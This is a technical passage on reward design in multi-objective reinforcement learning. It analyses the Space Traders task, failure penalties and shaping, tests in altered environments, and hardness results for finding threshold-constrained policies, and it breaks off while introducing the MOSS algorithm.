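| A to failure | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| B to home | 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| B to failure | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

This gives another proof that the ranking stays the same. Doubling turns a success rate of p into 2p, and the shaping then subtracts the starting state's potential, which is 1. The doubling doesn't change the agent's choices, because the threshold doubles too.

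If the redesign is only shaping, its success is surprising, because shaping did not change the final policies in Deep Sea Treasure. The redesign changed the final policy from ID to DI in every run with a falling learning rate. This difference comes from how the Space Traders agent keeps its running total.

Suppose first that the agent added up the rewards it actually received. By the time it reached state s, its shaping rewards would add up to Φ(s) − Φ(s₀), by the same cancellation as in the proof. The shaping still to come would add −Φ(s) to the value of each action in s. When the agent added its past rewards to these values to compare its actions, shaping would contribute a total of −Φ(s₀) for every action, state and history. If the designer moved the threshold by the same amount, each comparison would come out as it did without shaping.

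In Space Traders, every ship that reaches B has received a success reward of 0 so far, whichever route it took. An agent using actual rewards would therefore give the three routes home success totals of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, always choose the direct one, and end up with ID again.

The algorithm that Ding and colleagues use adds up average rewards instead. For the direct route out, the average shaping reward is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, although every ship that reaches B received 0. The two no longer cancel, so the agent's total for a surviving ship still includes the difference of −0.1, which comes from the lost ships' penalty.

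More generally, each step leaves a remainder equal to the average potential of the action's possible next states minus the potential of the actual next state. The remainder is zero if the action has only one possible result or if all its results have the same potential. In Space Traders, B has a potential of 1 and failure has a potential of 0, so the remainder on reaching B is minus the chance of failure. Wiewiora's result doesn't cover this case, because the agent keeps its averages in a second table, and changing the first guess in the main table would never put −0.1 in the second.

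The effect therefore depends on which rewards the algorithm averages together, a detail that is easy to get wrong. The published version keeps one average for each state and action. Vamplew and Foale (2026) instead describe the same method as using the expected reward of each transition from a state, through an action, to the next state. Under that description, the average for flying direct from A and arriving at B would be 0, because only successful trips count towards it. The redesigned reward would then lead to ID, just like the original one.

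The table of averages does have a practical advantage after training, when the agent still needs its running total. Vamplew and Foale note that the agent can calculate this total from the averages, without the costly sensors that measuring real rewards may require. In the redesigned task, a ship at B only has to know which route it took to look up the −0.1 in the table.

### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

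The redesign is an example of a broader idea that *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) sets out for agents with a single reward. Researchers usually give an agent the designer's goal as its reward. Sorg and colleagues argue that this is often a mistake when the agent is limited, for instance because it can plan only a few steps ahead or can't see everything that matters. The designer should then choose whichever reward leads this particular agent to do best at the designer's goal, even if the reward differs from that goal.

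In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears in another corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it needs eight to foresee a meal. If it plans fewer steps and is rewarded only for eating, it often sees no difference between its options and moves at random.

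Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for doing things that the bird hadn't done recently. If the bird had last taken an action in its current position n steps ago, taking it again earned a bonus proportional to 1 − 1/n. This led it to search the corridors systematically. At intermediate planning depths the bonus helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that could plan two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for eating. With no planning, the bird moved at random under any reward. At a depth of eight or more, no bonus could improve on the reward for eating alone.

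In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see a worm only when it was in the same square. The results, averaged over 200 trials of 200,000 steps, were:

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Best reward found, with the bonus | 74.5 |
| Remembers which places it has checked, reward for eating only | 115.3 |

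With the designer's true goal as its reward, the limited bird did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and only 0.147 on eating. This reward made up for much of what the bird couldn't see, but an agent with a proper memory still did better.

The Space Traders agent has a different limit, because at B it can't take into account the trips that never reached B. The penalty for failure adds some of that information to its running total. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that a special reward is no longer useful when the agent has no limits. Space Traders also fits this conjecture, since the agent that compares complete policies nearly always finds DI with the original reward if its learning rate falls.

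The bird's reward is riskier for the designer than the Space Traders redesign because it changes the agent's goal. A more capable bird with the same reward would probably spend its time touring the grid and eat less. The Space Traders redesign doesn't change the ranking of policies, so a better learner would still aim for DI. If the learner doesn't add up averages in the required way, the redesign doesn't help, but it doesn't make the agent's goal any worse.

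Neither reward is much use unless the designer knows which learner will receive it, so good rewards are hard to find. Sorg and colleagues simulated their agents with many candidate rewards and kept the one that produced the most worms. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that this exhaustive search doesn't scale to large problems, and that computing the best reward is still a major challenge. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis propose adjusting the reward gradually while the agent is acting, so that its experience guides the search.

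A search of this kind would be easy in Space Traders, and the designer wouldn't need to know the best policy. The designer could try several penalties, adjust the threshold to match each one, train an agent with a decreasing learning rate, and measure its success rate and average time over many trips. With accurate estimates, penalties below 0.25 would produce agents that succeed 90% of the time and take an average of 19.9 units of time. Larger penalties would produce agents with the same success rate that take an average of 14.5.

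## Testing the design in altered environments

With a falling learning rate, all 20 agents trained on the redesigned reward found DI, but they learned in the environment for which Ding and colleagues had written that reward. A designer also needs to know whether the reward still works after a route becomes safer or the client changes the threshold. Ding and colleagues tested the design in one altered environment, where it failed. The other tests below are original calculations, which again assume that every value in the agent's table is exactly right.

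### A failure that takes longer to show

The altered environment has a third state, C, which delays the failure on the direct route out. If pirates stop a ship on its way to B, the ship enters C before it reaches the end state for failure. The reward follows the same rule as before, so the −1 now arrives one step later. The policies succeed as often as before, and DI is still the target.

Ding first ran this test with a constant learning rate, and the journal version of the later paper added runs with a falling one. In each case, 20 agents learned with the delayed penalty:

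| Final policy | Immediate penalty, falling rate | Delayed penalty, falling rate | Immediate penalty, constant rate | Delayed penalty, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (target) | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ID | 0 | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| II | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| IT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TI | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding one step changed the result from 20 successes to 20 failures. The agent ended up with ID, as it had under the original reward.

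The cause is the accumulated expected reward. When a ship leaves A by the direct route, its next success reward is now 0 whether it arrives at B or enters C, so the average for that action is 0 instead of −0.1. The −1 counts towards the average for C, which a ship that reaches B has never entered. The agent therefore arrives at B with a success total of 0, as it did under the original reward, and makes the same choices that led it to ID under that reward.

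This explanation assumes that C lies only on the failing branch, as the reported total of 0 at B implies. Ding and colleagues describe C as the state that follows the choice of the direct route, which could mean that every direct flight passes through it. In that case, the agent would add C's average reward of −0.1 to its total even when the ship survived, and it would learn DI.

The extra state doesn't make the task harder for every learner. In this variant, the agent that compares complete policies found DI in all 20 runs with a falling learning rate and in 10 of 20 runs with a constant one.

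The position of the delay also matters. If the extra state delayed failures of teleportation from A instead, the agent would misjudge its options after teleporting out, but it would still learn DI, because no policy that starts with teleportation meets the threshold. Delaying a failure on the way home would do no harm either, since the agent has no decisions left by then. A designer who tried only these two delays would wrongly conclude that the reward works despite delays.

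### Moving the penalty forward

The designer can repair the reward by giving −1 when the ship enters C and 0 when it leaves. Each episode's total stays the same, so the ranking of the policies and the threshold of 0.76 don't change. The average success reward for leaving A by the direct route is −0.1 again, and the agent learns DI.

In terms of potential-based shaping, the repair changes C's potential. Penalising only the final failure gives C a potential of 1, the same as B, although a ship in C is already lost. Applying the penalty on entry to C gives C a potential of 0, like the end states, which leaves the useful −0.1 in the agent's total at B.

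Ding and colleagues conclude from the failure that the structure of an environment may make it "difficult or impossible" to find a suitable reward. Their experiment supports "difficult" but not "impossible". Penalising ships when they reach a failure state doesn't work in this variant, but moving the penalty one step earlier is enough to solve it.

The repair is easy because a ship in C is certain to fail. Suppose instead that C stands for a damaged ship with an even chance of still reaching B. If 80% of direct flights reach B undamaged and 20% enter C, the leg still succeeds 90% of the time. With a penalty only for lost ships, an undamaged ship again arrives at B with a total of 0 and takes the direct route home, so the agent ends up with ID.

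The designer could give a reward of −0.5 on entry to C, then +0.5 if the ship recovers or another −0.5 if it doesn't. The average for the direct route out is then 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1, and the average for C is 0. Every ship that took the direct route arrives at B with −0.1, damaged or not, and the agent learns DI. But the designer now has to know the chance of recovery, while the first redesign required only a list of outcomes that count as failures.

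### A safer route home

The next test leaves the states and the reward rule alone and changes one probability. Suppose that the direct route home succeeds 95% of the time instead of 90%. Its average time rises slightly, from 7.9 to 7.95 units, because more ships complete the trip. The policies that use this route change as follows:

| Policy | Old average return | New average return | Meets the 88% threshold now? |
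|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (0.9, −19.9) | (0.95, −19.95) | Yes |
| DD | (0.81, −12.61) | (0.855, −12.655) | No |
| TD | (0.765, −6.715) | (0.8075, −6.7575) | No |

DI still succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average, so it is still the fastest policy that meets the threshold.

With the redesigned reward, the direct route home has an average success reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. After a direct trip out, the agent's total for going home the same way is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. This is above 0.76, so the agent prefers the direct route home to the slower indirect one. But the resulting policy, DD, scores 2 × 0.855 − 1 = 0.71, which is too low, so at A the agent rejects the direct route out and ends up with ID.

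Making a route safer leads the agent to a slower policy. The only loss here is time, since ID takes 5.45 units longer than DI but succeeds more often.

Repeating the calculation for other success rates on the direct route home shows how narrow the benefit of the redesign is:

| Success rate of the direct route home | Best policy | Learned with the original reward | Learned with the redesigned reward |
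|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.88 | DI | DI | DI |
| 0.88 to 0.93 | DI | ID | DI |
| 0.93 to 0.978 | DI | ID | ID |
| Above 0.978 | DD | DD | DD |

The redesign improves the result only when the success rate is between 0.88 and 0.93, a range that happens to include the original value of 0.90. A designer who lowered the success rate to 0.87 and saw the agent learn DI could not attribute this to the redesign, because the original reward also leads to DI at that rate.

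### How large the penalty should be

The reward fails at 95% because the agent doesn't subtract enough for the ships lost on the way out, and a larger penalty increases that amount. The earlier formula for the direct route out extends to other routes and thresholds. Let p be the chance of success on the first leg, q the chance of success on the second, θ the required success rate and c the penalty for failure. When the agent reaches B, the first leg has added −(1 − p)c to its total, and the second leg is worth q(1 + c) − c. Comparing the sum with the rescaled threshold, θ(1 + c) − c, shows that the agent accepts the second leg if

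q > θ + (1 − p)c / (1 + c).

The true requirement is q > θ/p, which is still about 0.978 after a direct trip out. The agent's requirement depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for failure | Success rate the agent requires on the way home |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.97 |
| 44 | 0.978 |
| Very large | 0.98 |

Any penalty above about 2.33 would make the agent reject a route home with a success rate of 0.95 and learn DI. To match the true requirement exactly, the penalty must be c = θ / (p − θ), which is 0.88 / 0.02 = 44 for the direct route out.

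This figure depends heavily on p. If the direct route out succeeded 95% of the time, the matching penalty would be about 12.6, and at 99% it would be 8. For teleportation, where p is below θ, no penalty matches, because no trip home is safe enough. A designer who wants an exact match therefore needs to know the transition probability, which the redesign was meant to make unnecessary. A single penalty also couldn't match two routes out that both met the threshold but had different success rates.

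An exact match may not be necessary, though. The user accepts a failure rate of up to 12%. With a very large penalty, the agent in effect subtracts the 10% lost on the way out and allows a failure rate of 2% on the way home. The correct allowance is about 2.2%, because only 90% of ships make the second trip. With a penalty of 1, the agent allows 7%. A very large penalty is therefore close to correct here and errs on the side of safety.

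A larger penalty doesn't help with the three-state variant, however. When the penalty arrives in C, the first leg adds 0 to the agent's total at B, and the term with c disappears from the agent's requirement. The penalty's size matters only if the designer applies it earlier. If failures are delayed and the direct route home also succeeds 95% of the time, the designer has to both apply the penalty earlier and raise it above 2.33.

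### A different threshold

The redesign can also fail without any change to the environment. If the client lowers the required success rate from 88% to 78%, the best deterministic policy is TI, which succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units. The redesigned threshold is then 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56.

After teleporting to B, the agent's total for the direct route home is −0.15 + 0.8 = 0.65, so it accepts that route. But teleporting out and flying home directly succeeds only 76.5% of the time, so the agent rejects teleportation at A and ends up with IT, which is as safe as TI but takes 12 units.

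The same calculation for every threshold, with a penalty of 1 and with a very large one, gives:

| Required success rate | Best policy | Learned, penalty of 1 | Learned, very large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | TT | TT | TT |
| 0.70 to 0.7225 | TT | TT | DT |
| 0.7225 to 0.75 | DT | DT | DT |
| 0.75 to 0.765 | DT | DT | TI |
| 0.765 to 0.825 | TI | IT | TI |
| 0.825 to 0.85 | TI | TI | TI |
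| 0.85 to 0.90 | DI | DI | DI |
| 0.90 to 1 | II | II | II |

A very large penalty solves the problem at 78% but causes errors at some lower thresholds. At 71%, for example, the agent becomes too cautious after teleporting out and learns DT, although TT is safe enough and takes no time.

No intermediate penalty works for every threshold either. The agent learns DT at thresholds just below 0.765 only if the penalty is under about 5.7, and it learns TI at thresholds just above 0.765 only if the penalty is at least 9. The designer can choose a new penalty whenever the client chooses a new threshold, but rescaling the threshold alone isn't always enough.

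### A procedure for testing a reward

These failures are easy to find in Space Traders because the best policy is known. A designer working on a larger task can use the same approach on small models of it:

1. **Build a small model.** It should include the decisions and risks that matter in the full task, but have few enough states to list every deterministic policy. With three actions per state, ten states give 59,049 policies, which a computer can check quickly.
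2. **Change one feature at a time.** Add a delay before each kind of failure, then vary each transition probability, then the threshold. Include values on both sides of any point where the best policy changes.
3. **Find the best policy in each version.** Calculate every policy's average return for the original objectives and apply the client's threshold. Using the redesigned reward here could hide a mistake in the redesign.
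4. **Calculate what the learner should do with exact values.** Start with the last decision and work backwards, using the learner's own rule for adding up past rewards.
5. **Train the learner repeatedly, with a learning rate that falls to zero.** Compare its final policies with those from steps 3 and 4, then repeat the training with the learning rate planned for the full task.
6. **Run the original reward through the same tests.** A version in which both rewards lead to the best policy gives no evidence that the redesign helps.

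If the calculation in step 4 gives the wrong policy, the reward doesn't suit the learner, and more training won't help. If the calculation gives the right policy but the trained agents don't find it, the likely causes are too little training or exploration, or an error in the program. If the agents fail only with the constant learning rate, noise is probably responsible.

The falling learning rate matters because noise can make a bad design appear to work, as well as cause a good one to fail. In the test with a 95% success rate, the agent's total for going home directly is 0.8, only 0.04 above the threshold of 0.76. With a constant learning rate, a few failures could push the estimate below the threshold, and some runs might then end with DI by luck.

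The number of runs limits what the designer can conclude. If all 20 runs succeed, a true success rate below about 86% is unlikely, because a rate of 86% would give only a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. So 20 good runs don't rule out a failure rate of one in ten. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) published the data from their experiments as *Value-based MORL for stochastic environments data.zip*, so other researchers can check individual runs as well as the final counts.

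After testing each change separately, the designer should test changes in combination, since a repair for one can leave the problem caused by another unsolved. The designer can't try every combination and should start with the changes most likely to occur in the full task. Success in the small models is weaker evidence than failure, because one failure shows that a rule isn't general, while a reward that passes every test may still fail in an untested version.

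Existing test problems are of little help with this. Ding and colleagues suggest that researchers may have missed these faults partly because the standard problems contained so little randomness. In the first widely used set, three of the four environments were deterministic, and the fourth had random transitions and rewards in only one state. MO-Gymnasium, a newer collection, includes more randomness, but often only in the starting state. Ding and colleagues don't consider Space Traders and its variants a sufficient replacement, and they call for larger problems with varying amounts of randomness in both rewards and transitions.

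## Whether a general recipe for the reward is impossible

Ding and colleagues conclude from the three-state variant that designers can't rely on reward design as a general method, because a suitable reward may be "difficult or impossible" to find. They may be right, but they offer no proof, and the failure of one rule is weak evidence that others would fail.

A general recipe would take a description of any task and return a reward that leads the learner to the target policy. Whether one can exist depends on how much of the environment it may use, how long it may run, and whether a nearly optimal policy is good enough. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

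### A choice that depends on another branch

A stronger argument than the three-state variant starts from a small planning problem by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, in *Model-Lite Planning*. The agent takes an action that costs 1, and chance then sends it down one of two branches. On each branch it chooses between two sub-plans:

| Branch | Sub-plan | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
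| Rare (20% of episodes) | π₁ | 1 | 50 |
| Rare (20% of episodes) | π₂ | 0.5 | 10 |
| Common (80% of episodes) | π₃ | 0.75 | 30 |
| Common (80% of episodes) | π₄ | 0 | 0 |

Choosing π₄ means giving up. Bryce and colleagues used the example to argue that people should be able to postpone a trade-off. Someone who hoped for the rare branch but reached the common one can decide at that point whether success is still worth 30.

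Vamplew and colleagues use the same problem with a fixed requirement: at least 60% of episodes must succeed, at the lowest average cost. There are four combinations:

| Rare branch | Common branch | Average cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | π₃ | 35 | 0.8 |
| π₂ | π₃ | 27 | 0.7 |
| π₁ | π₄ | 11 | 0.2 |
| π₂ | π₄ | 3 | 0.1 |

The best combination is π₂ with π₃. Although π₂ fails half the time, the agent needs it in only one episode in five, and the 75% success rate on the common branch compensates for those failures.

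Multi-objective Q-learning doesn't find this combination, even with exact values. On the rare branch, it compares success totals of 1 and 0.5, rejects π₂ for missing the threshold, and ends up with π₁ and π₃, whose average cost is 8 higher. The failure penalty from Space Traders wouldn't help, because no failure can occur before the agent reaches a branch.

Vamplew and colleagues describe π₁ with π₃ as the best choice under ESR because each sub-plan meets the threshold on its own branch. An agent reaches this combination by applying the 60% requirement to each branch separately. That isn't quite ESR as defined earlier, which would score all four combinations −∞ because each includes some failed episodes.

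In Space Traders, the agent at B failed to account for ships lost on the way there. In the two-branch problem, no episode has been lost, but the agent lacks information about a branch it won't visit in this episode. To choose correctly on the rare branch, it needs to know how often the other branch occurs, which sub-plan it would choose there, and how often that sub-plan works.

Now suppose that π₃ succeeds 60% of the time instead of 75%. The combination π₂ with π₃ then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58% of episodes, which is too few, while π₁ with π₃ succeeds in 68%. The right choice on the rare branch has changed from π₂ to π₁, although nothing on that branch has changed. For other success rates, the best choice is:

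| Success rate of π₃ | Best choice on the rare branch |
|---|---|
| 0.625 or more | π₂ |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | π₁ |
| Below 0.5 | No combination reaches 60% |

The best combination also depends on how often each branch comes up. If the first branch came up in 70% of episodes and π₃ still succeeded 75% of the time, the best combination would be π₁ with π₄, which would succeed in 70% of episodes at an average cost of 36. The choice on both branches would be the opposite of the original one, even though all four sub-plans are unchanged.

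This rules out a large class of recipes. Suppose a designer uses the same single reward in the two versions where π₃ succeeds 75% and 60% of the time. Once an ordinary Q-learner is on the rare branch, it compares only the rewards it can still collect there. These rewards and their probabilities are the same in both versions, so the learner has the same preference between π₁ and π₂. No fixed reward can therefore make the right combination the only optimal one in both versions.

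The same holds for multi-objective Q-learning with a reward vector and a fixed threshold. This learner also uses its running total from the first step, but that step has the same rewards and probabilities in both versions.

The argument applies to any rule that sets each step's reward using only features of that step, such as whether it ends in failure or how long it takes. A more carefully designed penalty of this kind would still give the same rewards on the rare branch in both versions, so it would fail in at least one of them.

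A rule that looks further ahead can avoid the problem. Suppose the designer adds a success reward of 0.5 when the agent enters the rare branch, adds the success rate of π₃, 0.75, when it enters the common branch, and subtracts the same amount when the episode ends. Each episode's total stays the same, but the learner that adds up average rewards now reaches either branch with a running total of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7. On the rare branch, π₂ adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the total stays at 0.7, which meets the threshold, and the learner chooses π₂.

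If π₃ succeeds only 60% of the time, the running total is 0.58. The total for π₂ is then too low, and the learner switches to π₁. On the common branch, it chooses π₃ in both versions. (In the second version neither sub-plan reaches 0.6 by its calculation, so it takes the safer one.)

This reward works because it carries information from one branch to the other. The designer therefore has to know the success rate of π₃.

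### A reward for each environment, but none for all

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for what they call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible in an environment as well as on what happens. In their example, an agent must always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does.

An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action. A modal reward also depends on the transition function, so it can give −1 for entering any state from which the agent cannot return. These states differ from one environment to another.

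The theorem has two parts:

1. For any modal reward and any particular environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order.
2. Unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking, no single ordinary reward does this in every environment.

Both parts follow almost directly from the definitions. In a known environment, the designer can compute the modal reward for each state and action and use those values as an ordinary reward. If one ordinary reward gave the right ranking in every environment, the modal reward wouldn't really depend on the environment.

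Skalse and Abate argue that having a reward for each known environment isn't enough. For the instruction about returning to the start, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back there. They think this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they don't yet understand. The problem is also practical. If an agent trains in a simulator that understates a danger, an instruction to avoid states from which harm could quickly follow would be safer than one that only forbids the harm itself.

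The parallel with SER is close if the designer cares only about the target policy. In each version of the two-branch problem, a designer who knows the target policy can write a reward that encodes it, but no single reward works for both versions.

Modal tasks and threshold utilities differ when the reward must rank all policies correctly. When the designer knows every transition probability, a modal task always has an ordinary reward that does this, but Skalse and Abate also prove that a threshold utility usually has no such reward.

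A modal reward depends on the environment, while the right choice under SER also depends on what the agent does elsewhere. For example, if the agent will choose π₄ on the common branch, switching from π₂ to π₁ on the rare branch raises the success rate only from 10% to 20%, and neither choice is acceptable.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every recipe. It shows that no fixed reward suits every environment, but a recipe can return different rewards for different environments. A modal reward is a recipe of this kind, since it takes a transition function and returns an ordinary reward.

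A general recipe exists if the designer has unlimited time and a full description of the environment. For a finite task with a fixed number of steps, the designer can list all the deterministic policies, calculate their average returns, choose the best one, and write the reward that encodes it. A practical recipe would have to avoid that work or do it quickly.

### How hard it is to find the target policy

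The number of combinations doubles with every branch that offers two sub-plans, and the best combination can be hard to see even with three. Suppose that three branches are equally likely and at least 80% of episodes must succeed. Each branch has a safe sub-plan that always works and a risky one that saves money:

| Branch | Failure rate of the risky sub-plan | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 60 |
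| 2 | 30% | 50 |
| 3 | 30% | 50 |

The three failure rates can total at most 60 percentage points, because their average over the branches must not exceed 20%. The risk on branch 1 offers the largest saving, both overall and per point of risk, but it uses 35 points, which leaves too few for either of the other risks. Taking the risks on branches 2 and 3 is better, because together they save 100 and use exactly 60 points.

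If the failure rate on branch 3 rises from 30% to 31%, the agent can no longer take both of those risks. The best choice is then to take the risk on branch 1 alone, which reverses the earlier choice on all three branches.

This is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Here, the failure rates are the weights and the savings are the values. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false.

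McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the knapsack problem in a similar way. Their agent has one state and two actions, and at each step it packs an item or leaves it. They prove hardness for a cost limit that the agent must obey at every step. Nothing in their construction is random, so a deterministic policy's average cost equals its actual cost, and the same argument covers a limit on average cost.

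An older proof uses a different puzzle, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network of places has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) shows that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints on discounted returns is NP-hard, because the Hamiltonian cycle problem is a special case.

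A simple version of the connection works as follows. Each place is a state, and each action follows one link to another place. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state always leaves a place by the same link, so the agent either returns to its starting place every k steps or never returns. Count each visit to the starting place, including the one at the beginning, with a discount factor of γ. If the agent returns every k steps, its total is

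1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵏ).

With n places, k is at most n, and it equals n only if the agent visits every place once before it returns. Longer round trips give lower totals, so the designer can ask for the highest total that doesn't exceed 1 / (1 − γⁿ). With ten places and γ = 0.9, that limit is about 1.535. A nine-step loop has a total of 1.632, which exceeds the limit, and a policy that never returns has a total of 1. The best permitted policy therefore has a total of about 1.535 if and only if the network has a round trip that visits every place once.

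The conference version, *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes and Hamiltonian cycles* (1997), notes that the constrained problem can be solved in polynomial time after a minor modification. The modification probably allows randomised policies, which are much easier to optimise under a limit on an average.

### What this implies for recipes

None of these papers is about reward design, so the following argument is an inference from their results. Suppose a recipe could take any environment's description and the required threshold and always return a suitable reward in polynomial time. Suppose also that a learner could always reach the target policy under that reward in polynomial time. Anyone with the description could then simulate the environment, run the recipe, and train the learner. This would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

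Learners usually explore at random, so a more realistic guarantee would be that they succeed with high probability. Such a guarantee would give an efficient randomised method for every problem in NP, which computer scientists also consider very unlikely.

The inference does not determine whether the hard step is constructing the reward or learning from it. If the reward encodes the answer, learning is easy, but constructing the reward requires finding the answer first. If the designer keeps the original two objectives and the threshold, constructing the reward takes no work, but the learner has to solve the whole problem. Other rewards can divide the work differently, but no division makes both steps fast in every case.

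This is also a worst-case result, and many ordinary cases are easy. In the branch problem, suppose every branch is equally likely and every failure rate is a whole percentage. A program can go through the branches one by one and record the largest saving for each total risk used so far. With 50 branches, it keeps at most 5,001 totals, although there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and designers seldom know failure rates that precisely. Long sequences of risky steps are harder because the program has to multiply probabilities, and the products need more and more digits.

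### Getting close in polynomial time

An efficient recipe might still exist if the designer accepts a nearly optimal policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds such policies under a limit on an average. McMahan says it answers a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, since the proof of hardness.

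The algorithm adds a number called a value demand to the agent's state. This is the average future reward the agent must still achieve. When the agent acts, it sets a new demand for each state that might come next. The immediate reward plus the average of these new demands, weighted by the probability of each state, must be at least the current demand. Among the policies that meet their demands, the algorithm looks for the one with the lowest value of the constrained quantity, such as the failure rate.

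In the two-branch problem, the reward is minus the money spent, so a demand works like a spending allowance. Suppose the agent starts with an average allowance of 27. The first action uses 1, leaving an average of 26, which can be divided as 10 on the rare branch and 30 on the common one, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26. On the rare branch, the agent then has only enough for π₂. The overall failure rate is 30%, within the permitted 40%, and no smaller allowance keeps it within that limit.

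If π₃ succeeds only 60% of the time, an allowance of 27 leads to a failure rate of 42%, so the algorithm has to raise the allowance to 35. The agent then arrives on the rare branch with 50 available and chooses π₁. The agent's state now includes the information about the other branch that was missing from its running total.

There can be exponentially many possible demands and ways to split them. McMahan's algorithm rounds the demands to a grid and sets them for one next state at a time, as approximation methods for the knapsack problem do with items. The resulting policy always respects the limit, and its average reward is at most ε below the best possible, where the designer chooses ε. The bound on the running time is proportional to

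H⁷ S⁵ A r³ / ε³,

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and r the size of the largest reward. This is polynomial but steep. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128.

Space Traders meets the conditions for this guarantee. The success rate is the average of a reward of 1 or 0, so the 88% requirement is a limit on an average. DI is 5.4 time units faster than the next-fastest policy that meets the requirement, so the algorithm must return DI for any ε below 5.4.

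The guarantee has several conditions, though:

- The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, which an ordinary Q-learner never estimates.
- The size of the rewards must not grow faster than polynomially with the size of the problem. A second version of the algorithm allows much larger rewards and promises to come within a chosen percentage of the best, but it requires every reward to be non-negative. It therefore doesn't apply directly to Space Traders, where the time rewards are negative.
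- There can be only one constraint of this kind. With two, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, so a designer who limits both the failure rate and the average fuel use loses the guarantee.
- The agent's choice can depend on its current demand as well as on the environment's state.

The last condition matters for reward design because even getting close to the best score is NP-hard in general if the learner may use only the environment's state. In the network example, a policy that depends only on the current place and stays within the limit scores either 1.535 or 1, so an algorithm that always came within 30% of the best score could be used to tell whether the network has a complete round trip. The same is true of larger networks if γ = 1 − 1/n. This hardness doesn't contradict McMahan's result, because his agents can leave the same place by different links on different visits.

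When the learner's state includes the demand, his algorithm provides an efficient recipe of a sort. The designer runs it to get a nearly optimal policy, then writes a reward that encodes that policy. As with any reward that encodes the answer, training adds nothing unless the designer can't impose the policy directly.

A limit on every episode is easier to handle in one respect. McMahan and Zhu study agents that must never exceed a budget, such as a car that can't use more fuel than it has on any trip, whatever its average use. They add how much of the budget has been used to the agent's state and remove every action that could exceed the budget. This leaves an ordinary task with a single reward, which any standard method can solve.

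Suppose the shipping company in Space Traders wants the highest success rate with no round trip longer than 18 time units. After an indirect route out, a ship has 6 units left, enough only for teleportation. After a direct route out, it has at least 12, enough for any route home. If the state includes the elapsed time, ordinary Q-learning would learn DI, which has the highest success rate of the permitted policies, at 90%. The agent needs to remember only the elapsed time, because a limit on each trip doesn't depend on what happens to other ships.

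Even this method isn't always fast, because the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially. McMahan and Zhu show that it is efficient when the costs have few digits. They also prove that finding even one permitted policy is NP-hard in general when there are two or more budgets.

### Which versions of "impossible" hold

Ding and colleagues don't specify what a recipe may know or how long it may take, and the answer depends on both:

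| Version of the claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In some known environments, no reward leads to the target policy | False if the target is deterministic and depends only on the state | A single reward can encode the answer, and ordinary Q-learning can find it |
| No fixed reward works in every environment | Proved for ordinary and multi-objective Q-learning | The two versions of the two-branch problem need opposite choices on the rare branch |
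| No rule based only on each step's own features works in every environment | Proved for the same learners | Such a rule gives the same rewards on the rare branch in both versions |
| No efficient recipe and efficient learner together always find the exact best policy | Proved only on the assumption that P ≠ NP | They would solve an NP-hard problem |
| No efficient recipe always leads to a nearly optimal policy | False under McMahan's conditions | The designer can compute such a policy first and then encode it |
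| No simple recipe is reliable on the tasks that designers actually face | Supported but not proved | The known failures are in very small problems, and NP-hardness concerns the worst case |

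## Changing the learner instead of the reward

A designer who can't find a suitable reward for multi-objective Q-learning can keep the original objectives and threshold and change the learner instead. In Space Traders, the new learner has to account for the ships that never reach B. Ding and colleagues tried two ways to do this within Q-learning. Other researchers optimise the whole policy at once, or let the reward change during training. As before, the calculations below are original unless a source is named.

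### Counting the episodes that went elsewhere

The first attempt by Ding and colleagues is an algorithm called MOSS, short for multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning. It keeps an average return E for all episodes, and three statistics for each state s:

- p(s), the share of episodes that visit s
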